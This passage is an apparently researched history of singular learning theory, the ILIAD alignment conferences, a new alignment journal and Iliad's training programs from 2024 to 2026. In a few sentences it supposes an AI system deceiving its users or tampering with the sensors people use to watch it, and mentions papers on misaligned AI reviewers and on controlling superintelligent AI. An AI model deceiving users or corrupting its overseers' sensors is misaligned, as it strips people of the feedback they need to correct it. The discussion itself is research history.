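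Timaeus concluded from its 2024 papers that it had validated singular learning theory (SLT) within the science of deep learning. The reviewers had accepted narrower claims, that researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) in networks of useful size and that changes in it line up with changes in small transformers. This is an achievement for a theory that hardly anyone in machine learning was using in 2022, but it does not show whether SLT explains why the transformers change.

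### Who organizes and who submits

Timaeus and its collaborators contributed to HiLD but did not organize it. Safety researchers have a much larger role in the workshops on mechanistic interpretability. The first took place at ICML in 2024 and the second at NeurIPS in 2025. The organizers of the second included Neel Nanda, first author of the grokking study and leader of an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and academic researchers such as Martin Wattenberg and Sarah Wiegreffe (NeurIPS, 2025).

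The second workshop drew more than 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proposal for a third edition at ICML in 2026. Andrew Lee and Iván Arcuschin Moreno, who wrote the proposal, gave both safety and scientific understanding as reasons for the field to exist. They also planned a debate between researchers who want to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible and those who want only enough understanding to help with a practical task.

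Safety researchers could organize openly here partly because they had helped create the subject. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) also had broad entry requirements, inviting any paper that argued convincingly that it advanced the use of a network's internal states to understand the network. A paper on the LLC could qualify, but so could many papers with no theory of training. The attendance therefore shows that a safety-motivated subject can become popular at a mainstream conference, but it is little evidence of how popular SLT is.

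Another workshop series had almost the same ambition as the SLT group but did not make the alignment argument. Its workshop on scientific methods for understanding deep learning at NeurIPS 2024 promoted experiments that could confirm or refute theories about networks. According to NeurIPS, its second goal was to build a community out of researchers "currently scattered in several subfields". Tom Goldstein, who had helped organize HiLD that summer, spoke first.

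The *Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning* followed on 26 April 2026 at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro. The keynote speakers were David Bau, Jeremy Cohen, Julia Kempe, Richard Baraniuk and Matthieu Wyart, all from universities or research institutes, though Kempe also worked at Meta. Bau is well known for interpretability research, which also interests safety researchers, but no keynote speaker came from a safety organization.

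Harvard's Kempner Institute included more neuroscience in its meeting *Learning Dynamics in Natural & Artificial Intelligence*, on 2–4 September 2026. The program lists 22 talks, on subjects from mouse olfaction to the training of language models. Several dealt with questions that the SLT group had studied for three years. Karolina Dziugaite spoke on the dynamics of memorization, Cole Gibson on the mechanisms behind in-context learning, and Aditi Raghunathan on designing models so that memorization and generalization can be separated. No talk title mentions safety or alignment, and the program lists no safety organization.

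The same academics keep appearing at these meetings. Kempe spoke in Rio and at Harvard, while Dziugaite and Surya Ganguli, another Harvard speaker, had co-authored papers at HiLD in 2024. By then, deep learning science already had a community whose members knew and invited one another. The SLT group had presented posters at its meetings and won one of its prizes, but had not helped set the program.

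### Use by other researchers

In March 2026, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) posted *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, a study of modular addition. None of the four authors had written the main Timaeus or Melbourne papers, but they made substantial use of singular learning theory, relying on it to derive predictions as well as to make a measurement.

Another example is an ICLR 2026 paper that addresses the objection that SLT describes a Bayesian learner and not SGD. According to the summary in Papernotes' *Almost Bayesian* (2026), the paper treats a long run of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. SGD can't move freely between all low-loss parameter settings, just as a fluid in porous rock reaches some spaces easily and others hardly at all. The paper uses the LLC to describe the complexity of the regions SGD can reach. It derives that SGD's long-run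 distribution over parameters is approximately the Bayesian posterior, corrected for how reachable each region is.

Vanessa Kosoy had asked for the theory to be extended to a practical learning procedure, and this comes close. But it mainly concerns where SGD finally settles. The developmental stages occur before that, so an account of the final distribution would not by itself explain their order or timing.

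Governments and companies helped fund the billion-parameter study of November 2026, another sign that SLT has attracted support beyond the usual safety funders. These examples are still few compared with the dozens of papers on learning dynamics at a single HiLD workshop. Most of those papers use other tools, including random matrices, solvable linear networks and direct measurements of curvature.

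Timaeus had also partnered with the British government's AI Security Institute on two projects, which it described in its review of 2024. One examined whether SLT could be used to tell if a model had passed a test by memorizing answers or by generalizing. The other was a search for theoretical limits on how far a model can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy its weights out of a secure system. The institute studies AI risks, so its interest shows that the methods appealed to another safety organization but does not show that mainstream researchers had adopted them.

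### What academic theorists think of SLT

The most direct academic assessment is by Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers who argued in April 2026 that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. Several of them had taken part in HiLD. Daniel Kunin and Blake Bordelon, for example, co-authored papers for the 2024 workshop, where Wang and colleagues won their award.

They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Like mechanics in physics, it would start from the forces on a system, here the gradients that change the parameters, and predict how the system moves. It would focus on averages and other coarse quantities and make numerical predictions that experiments can check.

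The effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is a good example. Suppose the loss has curvature c near a solution, and the learning rate is η. Each step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies the distance to the solution by (1 − ηc). If ηc is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the parameters move away from the solution. So gradient descent can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η.

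At a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100. In the two-weight model, gradient descent could therefore settle at a = b = 1, where the greatest curvature is 4, but not at a = 10 and b = 0.1, where it is about 200, even though the two solutions compute the same function and have the same LLC. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can now describe this effect in full networks as a penalty on curvature, at least when each step uses all the training data. Theorists have not yet finished extending the result to SGD and the more complicated optimizers used in practice.

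They discuss SLT and developmental interpretability in one friendly paragraph of their long survey. In their view, the group is "seeking the same goal", a fundamental mechanics of learning and a rigorous foundation for interpretability, with different tools. They think the two sides could borrow from each other. The paragraph does not cover how well SLT's predictions have held up.

The paragraph also describes the group as it was in 2023. Simon and colleagues cite the original agenda and say that the approach treats training as a sequence of phase transitions. The group had largely dropped that emphasis by February 2024. They also trace the approach to mechanistic interpretability, which is truer of Hoogland's agenda than of Murfet's work, which came from algebraic geometry. These theorists knew of the group through three years of papers, but their description still drew on its founding post.

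SLT has an obvious weakness by the standards Simon and colleagues set for their own theory. They want a theory that starts from a basic description of how networks are actually trained, but most of SLT's theorems start from a Bayesian learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that SGD need not find the parameters with the highest posterior probability, but cite experiments to defend SLT as a useful guide. Simon and colleagues allow working assumptions of this kind, as long as researchers test and eventually explain them.

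The two groups also differ on scale. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. The SLT group began with such cases because they allow exact answers. If Simon and colleagues are right, good agreement in a model with six inputs may not predict what happens in a large one.

### How far theorists share the safety case

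Simon and colleagues hope their theory will make AI easier to regulate and provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". They also tell safety and interpretability researchers that the communities should work together. The HiLD calls, by contrast, never mentioned safety.

They think theory could help largely through mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in that field often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, or that a circuit occupies an identifiable set of components. Theory could make these assumptions precise and show where they fail. It could also explain how mechanisms develop during training, which is very close to the original purpose of developmental interpretability.

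Even so, they claim only that theory might help, whereas the SLT group's central claim is that alignment requires a science of how networks learn. Their focus on averages also fits some safety problems badly, because a theory could predict a model's average error perfectly and still miss the rare situation in which the model deceives its users.

Some safety researchers doubt that even the milder claim is justified. *Quick Paper Review*, a response written from a safety perspective, describes pessimism about theory among both AI developers and academics. Its author thinks that all but perhaps three or four groups of independent safety researchers gave up on a theory of deep learning long ago. If so, the SLT group holds a minority view in its own community as well as in academia.

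The reviewer found the paper more convincing on the existence of a theory than on its usefulness. In this view, theorists have mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The main exception is the method for choosing a learning rate on a small model and reusing it on a large one. The theory behind it writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × width^c

where width is the number of neurons in a layer. With the right exponent c, the best value of η₀ stays nearly constant as the network grows, so engineers can find it cheaply. But the reviewer argued that a simple toy model or plain trial and error could have led to the same rule, and had heard from engineers that academic theories of this kind were of no practical use for large language models.

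The reviewer's other complaint, which is more serious for safety, is that learning mechanics does not try to discover which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. This applies less to the SLT group's newer measurements of individual heads and kinds of data, although researchers still need other methods to interpret the results.

In the discussion that followed, a commenter suggested instead that if sophisticated theories of the learning process explain so little about the most advanced models, the important complexity may lie in the data. This is close to the SLT group's own emphasis. The reviewer replied that the commenter's point was already clear from a well-known 2016 result, which showed that networks can memorize random labels. If a network can fit anything, its good generalization must come partly from the task it is given.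 But a rock would learn nothing from the same data, so the learning process matters too.

The reviewer then asked why anyone should expect a theory of data to be more useful than the theories that had disappointed so far. The toy models of superposition used much simpler mathematics and had led to interpretability tools that at least one leading laboratory used in production. The SLT group's best reply is probably its work with bracket strings, where researchers used measured responses to the data to change which solution a network learned. This is a practical use of theory on a question of generalization, but the networks were small transformers on an artificial task, and the critics want results on the models that companies deploy.

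## 2024 to 2026: the ILIAD conferences and their proceedings

In the early summer of 2024, while HiLD was choosing its prize papers, Gietelink Oldenziel was organizing a conference for a different audience. On 5 June, *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited applications for a meeting on the mathematical side of alignment as a whole. Singular learning theory (SLT), the entire subject of the Berkeley summit a year earlier, was one of its five tracks.

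### From one theory to several

The organizers suspected that the research directions in mathematical alignment had more in common than people assumed. Gietelink Oldenziel had already worked in two of them, co-founding Timaeus and working with Shai and Riechers on their study of belief states in transformers, which used a different theory.

The program also covered questions that SLT leaves open. SLT can help explain why training produced one solution and not another, but it doesn't define an agent or a goal, and anyone worried about deceptive AI needs both definitions. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, who work on such questions, were listed as speakers alongside Murfet.

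Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel called the theme "ecumenical" and said the goal was to find the "True Names" of alignment. Alignment researchers use this phrase for mathematical definitions of ideas such as "goal" that would remain accurate even when a powerful system optimizes against them.

Four of the tracks covered particular fields:

- **Singular learning theory.** Hoogland led the track on Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning.
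- **Computational mechanics.** This field describes a process by what an observer must remember of its past to predict its future. If a string alternates between 0 and 1, the last symbol is enough. Riechers led the track, and James Crutchfield, who pioneered the field, was among the speakers.
- **Agent foundations.** Researchers here try to state mathematically what agents are and how they reason, make decisions and cooperate. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann led the track.
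- **Causal incentives.** This group uses causal diagrams to work out what an agent gains by observing or influencing. Suppose a system earns reward for clicks. If the diagram has a path from its recommendations through users' tastes to their clicks, it may gain by changing those tastes. Tom Everitt led the track.

John Wentworth led the fifth track, on how the different approaches fit together and where the field should go. He praised the conference in an essay that December.

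The tracks ran alongside an unconference, in which participants proposed and led their own sessions. People could follow any number of tracks, or none. This suited a mixed audience, because a newcomer to SLT could attend Hoogland's sessions while specialists worked on their own problems. The Berkeley summit had offered less freedom, since its first week was a course of lectures.

An open program depends heavily on who attends. Tickets were free, and the organizers offered help with travel and lodging, but they received many more applications than they had room for, according to their replies to readers of *Announcing ILIAD*.

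### The three editions

All three conferences took place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley with its own guest rooms.

| Edition | Dates | Size | Speakers or attendees announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August–3 September 2024 | About 120 | Murfet, Hoogland, Shai, Riechers, Lucius Bushnaq, Everitt, Garrabrant, Wentworth, Kosoy, Fernando Rosas, Crutchfield |
| ODYSSEY | 25–29 August 2025 | More than 100 | Murfet, Hoogland, Shai, Riechers, Bushnaq, Wentworth, Garrabrant, Crutchfield, Jacob Hilton and others |
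| AENEID | 3–7 August 2026 | 150–200 planned | None in the announcement |

ODYSSEY kept the unconference format. *Announcing ILIAD2* (2025) added two topics to the first year's four: safety by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge, and scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't check directly. The conference's page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, lists guests from further away, such as Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute. For 2026, *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* repeated the same six topics and described plans for a larger meeting.

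Judging by the lists of topics and speakers, deep learning science made up roughly a third to a half of these programs. In 2024 it accounted for two of the five tracks, counting computational mechanics, which has been applied to transformers. Five of the eleven announced speakers (Murfet, Hoogland, Shai, Riechers and Bushnaq) had studied the internal structure of trained networks. In 2025 it accounted for two of the six topics and six of the fourteen people on the conference's page. These were the same five and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for formal explanations of what neural networks do. The figures are rough because participants filled much of the schedule themselves.

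The ILIAD conferences gave SLT researchers regular contact with other mathematicians in alignment, but SLT had to share the schedule with other topics. Someone who wanted three days on training dynamics alone was better off at a specialist meeting like the one in Amsterdam.

### What academics and alignment researchers held against each other

The organizers also wanted somewhere to publish besides the forums. By 2025 machine-learning conferences accepted a great deal of safety research, but they favored near-term problems that experiments could settle, so abstract or long-term work still lacked a good venue.

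*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) attributed part of this gap to how the two communities saw each other. Some academics considered alignment research sloppy or unsophisticated. They complained that alignment researchers reinvented known results, neglected earlier literature, failed to address the strongest criticism and showed hubris.

Some alignment researchers thought academic research was unacceptably slow, incremental and obsessed with credentials. They accused academics of avoiding the hard problems, keeping quiet in public about misleading work and sticking with approaches that had failed. The editors saw "substantial truth" in many complaints on both sides, but thought people often aimed them at the wrong targets.

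The SLT group's history partly supports each view. Murfet conceded a point in the comments on Skalse's forum post, sooner than most journals could have published such an exchange. The paper on developmental stages took far longer to be accepted, but by then its title no longer included an unsupported causal claim. Careful review is supposed to produce corrections like this, though a reviewer may not have asked for this one.

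The editors wanted to combine the strengths of journals and forums. A good journal finds experts to read a paper closely and makes its authors deal with earlier work, while a good forum publishes at once and draws responses from people who care about the subject. The editors considered researchers' time scarce and judged each rule by whether it wasted any. They also argued that game theory and cybernetics had both grown faster after an early conference led to a journal.

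### The first issue

The first issue contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. The editors had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they received enough and were satisfied with the overall quality.

The process took more than eight months, which the editors called "silly", especially for people who expect powerful AI soon. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, which the editors assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This was a serious mistake for a conference that covered both algebraic geometry and decision theory. The editors also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and the proceedings were not a main priority for any of them.

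### Paid reviews and a second abstract

The editors set a target of two months or less for ODYSSEY. Papers were due on 25 June, exactly two months before the conference opened, and provisionally accepted papers were eligible for featured talks there.

They also planned to pay reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favorable. Submissions would be public during review, and anyone could submit an unsolicited review and be eligible for payment. Discussion between authors and reviewers would stay private to encourage honesty.

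The most original change was the reviewer abstract. One reviewer would receive another $100 to write a second abstract, which would appear beside the authors' own. Experts may spend weeks reading a paper for a normal journal, but the journal makes public only that it accepted the paper. The instructions suggested 150 to 500 words on the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Reviewers were to describe a weakness explicitly instead of just calling something weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

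The editors accepted papers in any format and let authors publish the same work elsewhere. Academics could therefore submit with little extra work and still send the paper to a conference that counts toward a career.

The proceedings' editors told a reader that they generally wanted to avoid topics that existing venues already reviewed well, and gave almost all interpretability work as an example. By then, the SLT group's best papers were going to HiLD, ICLR and TMLR, so in deep learning science the proceedings would mostly attract work that those venues didn't want or couldn't judge.

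### What the second issue achieved

In *An Alignment Journal: Features and Policies* (2026), the editors reported that the first reviews arrived promptly but that reviewers were slow to continue the discussion after the conference. The editors had feared arguments between authors and reviewers over the new abstracts, but there were very few.

Paid review cost about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus $100 for the reviewer abstract. The experiment showed that this was affordable but left open whether paid review worked. The editors had not yet sent out the payments or surveyed the reviewers, and they could not separate the effect of the promised money from that of the approaching conference.

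The evidence for the reviewer abstracts is better because anyone can compare them with what the authors wrote. The editors published three examples, two of them about neural networks.

One of these papers is about when a very wide, untrained network behaves like a random function, with nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs. This requires the activation function, the nonlinear rule that each neuron applies to its input, to have an average of zero when its inputs follow a standard bell curve. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average of about 0.40. This positive average makes different inputs look more alike at each layer. With standard random weights, two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two. Subtracting the average from each ReLU output keeps the correlation at zero.

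The paper offered such networks as a test case for a conjecture from ARC about the limits of interpretability. Roughly, the conjecture is that if one of these networks has a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, such as never giving an output whose entries are all negative, then its structure should contain a short explanation of that property. The anonymous reviewer explained this clearly and told readers that the main theorem was useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", which the abstract did not indicate.

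The other paper models a predictor with limited capacity, which it can divide between circuits for single tasks and general circuits that help with every task. Small predictors use only single-task circuits, and general circuits appear abruptly above a certain size. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, warned that the model describes only the best possible division of capacity. It includes no learning process, and the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once. A reader who saw only the authors' abstract might easily have mistaken this threshold for a phase transition during training.

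One paper concerns networks before training and the other leaves training out, so neither studies training dynamics. The editors chose these papers to illustrate the new abstracts, so they may not be typical of the issue, but both fit the scope rule.

### Convergence in agent foundations

The third example came from Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations and had also written a paper for the 2024 conference. It concerns updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. Demski proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to replace its own decision procedure in problems that meet certain fairness conditions, provided it trusts itself to follow its own advice. Herrmann, who had led the agent foundations track, reviewed the paper and cautioned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions.

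The idea grew out of a conversation with Garrabrant at a Carnegie Mellon conference that spring, so it did not originate at ILIAD. But writing the paper for ODYSSEY led Demski to combine it with several other researchers' work. Sam Eisenstat's paper for the same conference, *Condensation*, gave a mathematical account of concepts that extended Wentworth's, despite philosophical differences between the two. Demski then wanted to rebuild his own results in Eisenstat's framework, and the philosopher Steve Petersen hoped to bring together several rival theories of abstraction.

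After a decade of watching colleagues in AI safety drift apart, Demski felt that their ideas were converging. The organizers had hoped for this in 2024. Still, this is one participant's impression, and the ideas he had in mind all came from agent foundations and theories of abstraction, not from SLT or developmental interpretability.

### From proceedings to journal

Iliad, the organization behind the conferences, later added a fellowship and a training course called the Iliad Intensive. It also gave operational help to a journal, which managing editors Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced in early 2026 in *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*. They described the ILIAD proceedings as a precursor to the journal. They hoped to open for submissions in April at the earliest and eventually to publish papers within about a month.

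Readers liked the idea but raised objections. One thought "alignment" was the wrong name for a journal that would cover most of theoretical AI safety. Another asked about speculative philosophy, which the editors were reluctant to include because a new technical journal could suffer if it seemed to lack rigor. A third pointed out that phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" would make ordinary academics feel the announcement was not for them. This was a problem for a project meant to bring the two communities together, and MacKinlay and Riedel agreed to write more conventionally.

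The journal kept the reviewer abstract, later renamed the review summary, and planned to pay reviewers much more. Under one proposed scale, they would earn $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with another $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600, and an excellent one, finished two weeks early and with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The editors considered roughly $3,000 a paper reasonable because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. But some of the reviewers they most wanted couldn't accept the money, including most government researchers and foreign students on education visas.

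Unlike the proceedings, the journal would be archival, so authors could not publish the same paper in another journal or at a conference. This would give its papers more standing, but a young researcher would have to choose between an unproven journal and a conference that employers already know.

In September 2026, *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* named eight senior editors, including Murfet, Kosoy and Andrew Saxe. Saxe, an established theorist of learning dynamics, had helped organize the first HiLD workshop. The SLT group had never helped run HiLD, but Murfet, one of its leaders, would now set the journal's standards together with Saxe. The advisers included Paul Christiano and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician on OpenAI's safety team who had won a Fields Medal that year.

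The journal covers learning theory, statistical physics and computational mechanics. But a paper's main claim must still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", and the editors reject interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The study of polygons in a toy model would probably qualify, because it tested a general formula against exact values. The study of stages in two small transformers would be a harder case, because its best results were measurements of those particular models.

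*The Alignment Journal* opened to everyone on 22 October, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced there. Its homepage then showed four papers under review and none published. One gives conditions under which a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another system's actions, even if each reviewer is misaligned. Another examines when small errors in an AI system's values lead to catastrophe, and a third proves that sufficiently capable general agents must contain a model of their world. The fourth surveys the weaknesses of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. None is about how networks learn. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total, and the editors had found three.

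## 2024 to 2026: recruiting physicists and mathematicians

In December 2024, John Wentworth, an independent researcher who had led a track at the first ILIAD conference, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) that the field was recruiting the wrong people. Readers were still arguing about it a year later.

### Wentworth's argument

Wentworth began with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He thought most alignment researchers likewise chose problems they could make progress on, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive. He took this as given, linking to other posts for evidence, and asked why it happens.

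Wentworth's main answer was a selection effect. Suppose two newcomers each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. Bob works on debate between AI systems. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob has some small, visible results, so he stays and his funders keep paying. After many such cases, most of the people left in the field are working on problems like Bob's. Wentworth acknowledged that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones, so the selection effect can explain a failure of the field only if there is independent evidence that the field has failed.

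He also thought individuals avoid hard problems without noticing. His third newcomer, Carol, realizes that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. Researchers might then miss its failures and lose the feedback they need for training. Carol wonders for a few seconds how to manage without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. Afterward she justifies this, for example by reasoning that the easier version will still help a little.

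Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people who can see where to start. In his experience these were most often physicists, and he gave the ILIAD participants as an example. He thought recruits needed roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, but he cared less about the credential and had only an undergraduate degree himself. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* he explained that he mainly meant knowing as much applied mathematics as physicists do. People usually start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they already understand and borrowing the tools. He had tried to train people without this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

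He blamed the university clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, for supplying the field with fairly typical science undergraduates. He also wanted the new physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they would reward one another for work on the hard problems.

### The replies

Wentworth's claim about recruitment was mostly wrong at MATS. A commenter with the program's figures replied that only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so cohorts had been undergraduates. In the latest round, student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and the careers service 80,000 Hours. But a fellow who has graduated may know much less mathematics than a physicist, so these figures don't show whether the field lacks people with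 the right skills.

Others doubted that physics training was what the field lacked. One thought the work required an unusual willingness to stay confused, and pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. Another saw a problem for funders, who have no easy way to tell good work from failing work if good work can go years without visible results. Recruiting better people would not solve this problem, and a talented physicist could be selected out of the field just as Alice was.

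Theorists also disagree about what the hard problems are. One commenter noted that the lists Wentworth relied on all differ, and that Paul Christiano had published 27 disagreements with the list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. The commenter guessed that persisting with failed agendas had done about as much damage as choosing easy ones.

Another commenter called theoretical research on agents "a castle in the clouds" and thought alignment became a serious subject only when researchers began experimenting with real models. The commenter objected to unrealistic assumptions, such as agents with unlimited computing power. Someone replied that such idealizations are normal in mathematics, and gave the example of the standard theorem that neural networks can approximate any function, which also ignores limits on size. This is a fair defense of the method, but physicists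 can usually test an idealized model against an experiment, and much of the theory of agents has no equivalent test.

Leo Gao compared Wentworth with the language researchers who had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. He argued that work that looks irrelevant can turn out to be a first step, since some of the most important papers on scaling had attracted little attention when they appeared. Wentworth answered that the test was whether research would still be relevant once the rest of the problem was solved. By that standard he thought well of interpretability. He considered most of the work poor, but he thought the field was close to what he wanted alignment to look like and might plausibly have handled the core problems with about ten times as much time. Deep learning science has much the same aims as interpretability, so Wentworth's argument counts less against it than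 the essay's tone suggests. But his remark about time implies that a good approach may be too slow.

Vanessa Kosoy agreed with Wentworth that any serious approach to alignment needs the broad goals of agent foundations. But she thought a separate community of physicists could easily repeat the mistakes of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered this research and had once supported her own. In her view, MIRI had been something of an echo chamber and, out of hubris, had not engaged enough with earlier research. When it more or less declared defeat, she said, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed.

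Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organize ILIAD, the conference that Wentworth praised, answered with a parody of Wentworth's story about Sam, an AI executive who adopts whichever theory of safety lets his company keep racing. In the parody, a physicist named John adopts whichever style of criticism saves him from having to understand other people's research.

In a longer reply, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that he shared some of Wentworth's concerns but was uncomfortable seeing ILIAD drawn into a culture war. He considered mathematical research on alignment neglected and possibly crucial. He also valued much of the work Wentworth dismissed, including interpretability, debate and demonstrations of alarming behavior, and worried that contempt for it would make theory harder to defend. He wrote that theory might come too late or never produce results, and that if it succeeded, it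 would be through engagement with ordinary experimental work. He quoted Adam Shai, who thought that researchers who reject the mainstream approach have to show that their own ideas can do something, partly to avoid fooling themselves.

The debate had changed little by the time two reviewers later assessed Wentworth's essay. One considered it harmful on balance, because much of what Wentworth criticized was a sensible preference for solvable problems. The other found the account of flinching insightful but doubted that researchers must always aim directly at the central problem. This reviewer thought people with good taste could do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity toward deep scientific understanding, a view close to the case for deep learning science.

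### A six-week residency

In its own programs, Iliad followed Wentworth's practical advice but didn't share his contempt for the mainstream. The first was a residency run with PIBBSS, an organization that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. It was held from 5 January to 13 February 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared research office. PIBBSS said the typical successful applicant would be a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, or someone with equivalent experience. The stipend was $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority.

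The call listed 35 possible research directions and marked 20 of them as more developed. Those 20 included most of the topics closest to deep learning science, such as the dynamics of stochastic gradient descent, degeneracy, and the geometry of ReLU networks. Residents worked with a mentor and used the mathematics they already knew.

Residents were meant to produce a research proposal. Iliad would then help them apply to philanthropic and government funders for another 6 to 24 months of support, either to start a research group or to join an existing project. Six weeks is too short for most research in mathematics, but it may be long enough for an experienced researcher to find out whether a new field has a problem worth working on.

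### The April 2026 Intensive

Iliad soon replaced the residency with two programs, described in *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*. The Intensive is a month of full-time teaching, and participants who do well can earn a place in the Fellowship, which is three months of mentored research. PIBBSS, now called PrincInt, helped run the first Fellowship from June to August.

The first Intensive took place in London in April. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants, and each student received $5,000 toward travel and housing. Classes ran from ten until six on 20 weekdays, for a total of about 130 hours of learning. Each day covered one module. Three modules were on alignment in general, five on learning, four on interpretability, five on agents and three on the limits of safety guarantees. The students attended lectures, read papers, held discussions, wrote code and did mathematical exercises.

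Iliad selected students mainly for mathematical expertise, normally shown by a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. MATS, by comparison, gave mathematics 7% of an applicant's score on its empirical track that summer. But the Intensive accepted 40% of its applicants, and MATS accepted about 5%. One prospective applicant had taken university courses in calculus and probability and had studied linear algebra and real analysis alone. The organizers replied that this would probably have been enough in April. Physicists normally cover most of this early in their first degree, so in practice the bar was far below the postdoctoral level Wentworth had in mind. (The organizers were trying to attract more applicants, so they may have been generous.)

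### One day on training dynamics

The learning modules begin with general principles and the puzzles of deep learning, then spend a day each on singular learning theory (SLT), training dynamics and data attribution. According to the course materials that Iliad published in May, the training dynamics module covers why SGD tends to find simple solutions and why new abilities sometimes appear suddenly. It also covers how the learning rate limits curvature, and a distinction between "lazy" and "rich" training that the SLT group's early papers had not emphasized.

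In lazy training, the parameters barely move from their random starting values. The network then behaves almost like a linear model, which theorists know how to solve. In rich training, the parameters change a lot and the network learns new features. The size of the starting parameters can determine which occurs. The module teaches this with deep linear networks.

The smallest of these is the model with two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab − 1)². At a learning rate of η, each step of gradient descent makes these changes:

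a → a + 2η(1 − ab)b

b → b + 2η(1 − ab)a

Each weight changes in proportion to the other one. If both start small, neither can grow quickly until the other has grown. At a learning rate of 0.001, two different starting points give these results:

| Starting weights | Steps until ab passes 0.1 | Steps until ab passes 0.9 | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.01, b = 0.01 | About 1,750 | About 2,850 | a = 1, b = 1 |
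| a = 10, b = 0 | 1 | 11 | a ≈ 10, b ≈ 0.1 |

Training from the large start is lazy. The weight a stays near 10, b moves by only 0.1, and the error shrinks by about a fifth at each step. Training from the small start is rich, since both weights grow a hundredfold. Almost nothing seems to happen for the first 1,750 steps, and then the model learns most of the task in the next 1,100.

A smooth equation produces the plateau and the later rise without any switch of a Bayesian posterior. A reader of Timaeus's founding notice raised this possibility in 2023. The module applies the distinction to grokking, which it presents as a move from lazy to rich training. On that view, a network first fits its training examples without changing its features much, and only later learns features that work on new examples.

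Students therefore learned SLT and a rival explanation of sudden learning on consecutive days. This is a better way to introduce a theory than the 2023 summit's, which left some participants believing that SLT had explained why neural networks generalize. A day on each theory is enough to learn the main ideas, but probably not to judge between the two.

The data attribution module also involves SLT. It compares three ways to estimate how a training example affects a model, including the Bayesian influence functions that Timaeus researchers helped develop, and shows where the degeneracy of neural networks makes the classical method fail.

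### How it went, and the rush to expand

According to Iliad's reflection, participants liked the course overall and recommended it, and most thought they would have struggled to find anything similar elsewhere. The organizers also reported that teaching quality was uneven and that the choice of topics did not convince everyone. About 20 people had written the materials, which may explain some of the unevenness. Someone involved with the Dovetail fellowship, another program for alignment researchers, later reported adding the materials to its reading list, where they were popular.

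Satisfaction is weak evidence that a program meant to produce researchers is working, but there was little else to measure a month after the course. Iliad still expanded its programs. *Announcing: Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* advertised four more Intensives in Berkeley and London between August and November, and a Fellowship from 7 September to 4 December with $6,000 a month for travel and housing. The announcement gave "estimated mathematical strength" as the basis for selection.

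In August, Iliad (2026) added three Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December. The organizers said they did so because they were pleased with the number and quality of applicants and believed that newcomers should start as early as possible, since powerful AI might arrive soon. The October cohort would last 11 weeks and the other two 14 weeks, with a choice of London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Technical Research Manager (Iliad Fellowship)* advertised a job managing the fellows' research, with a deadline of 13 September, six days after the fall Fellowship was due to begin.

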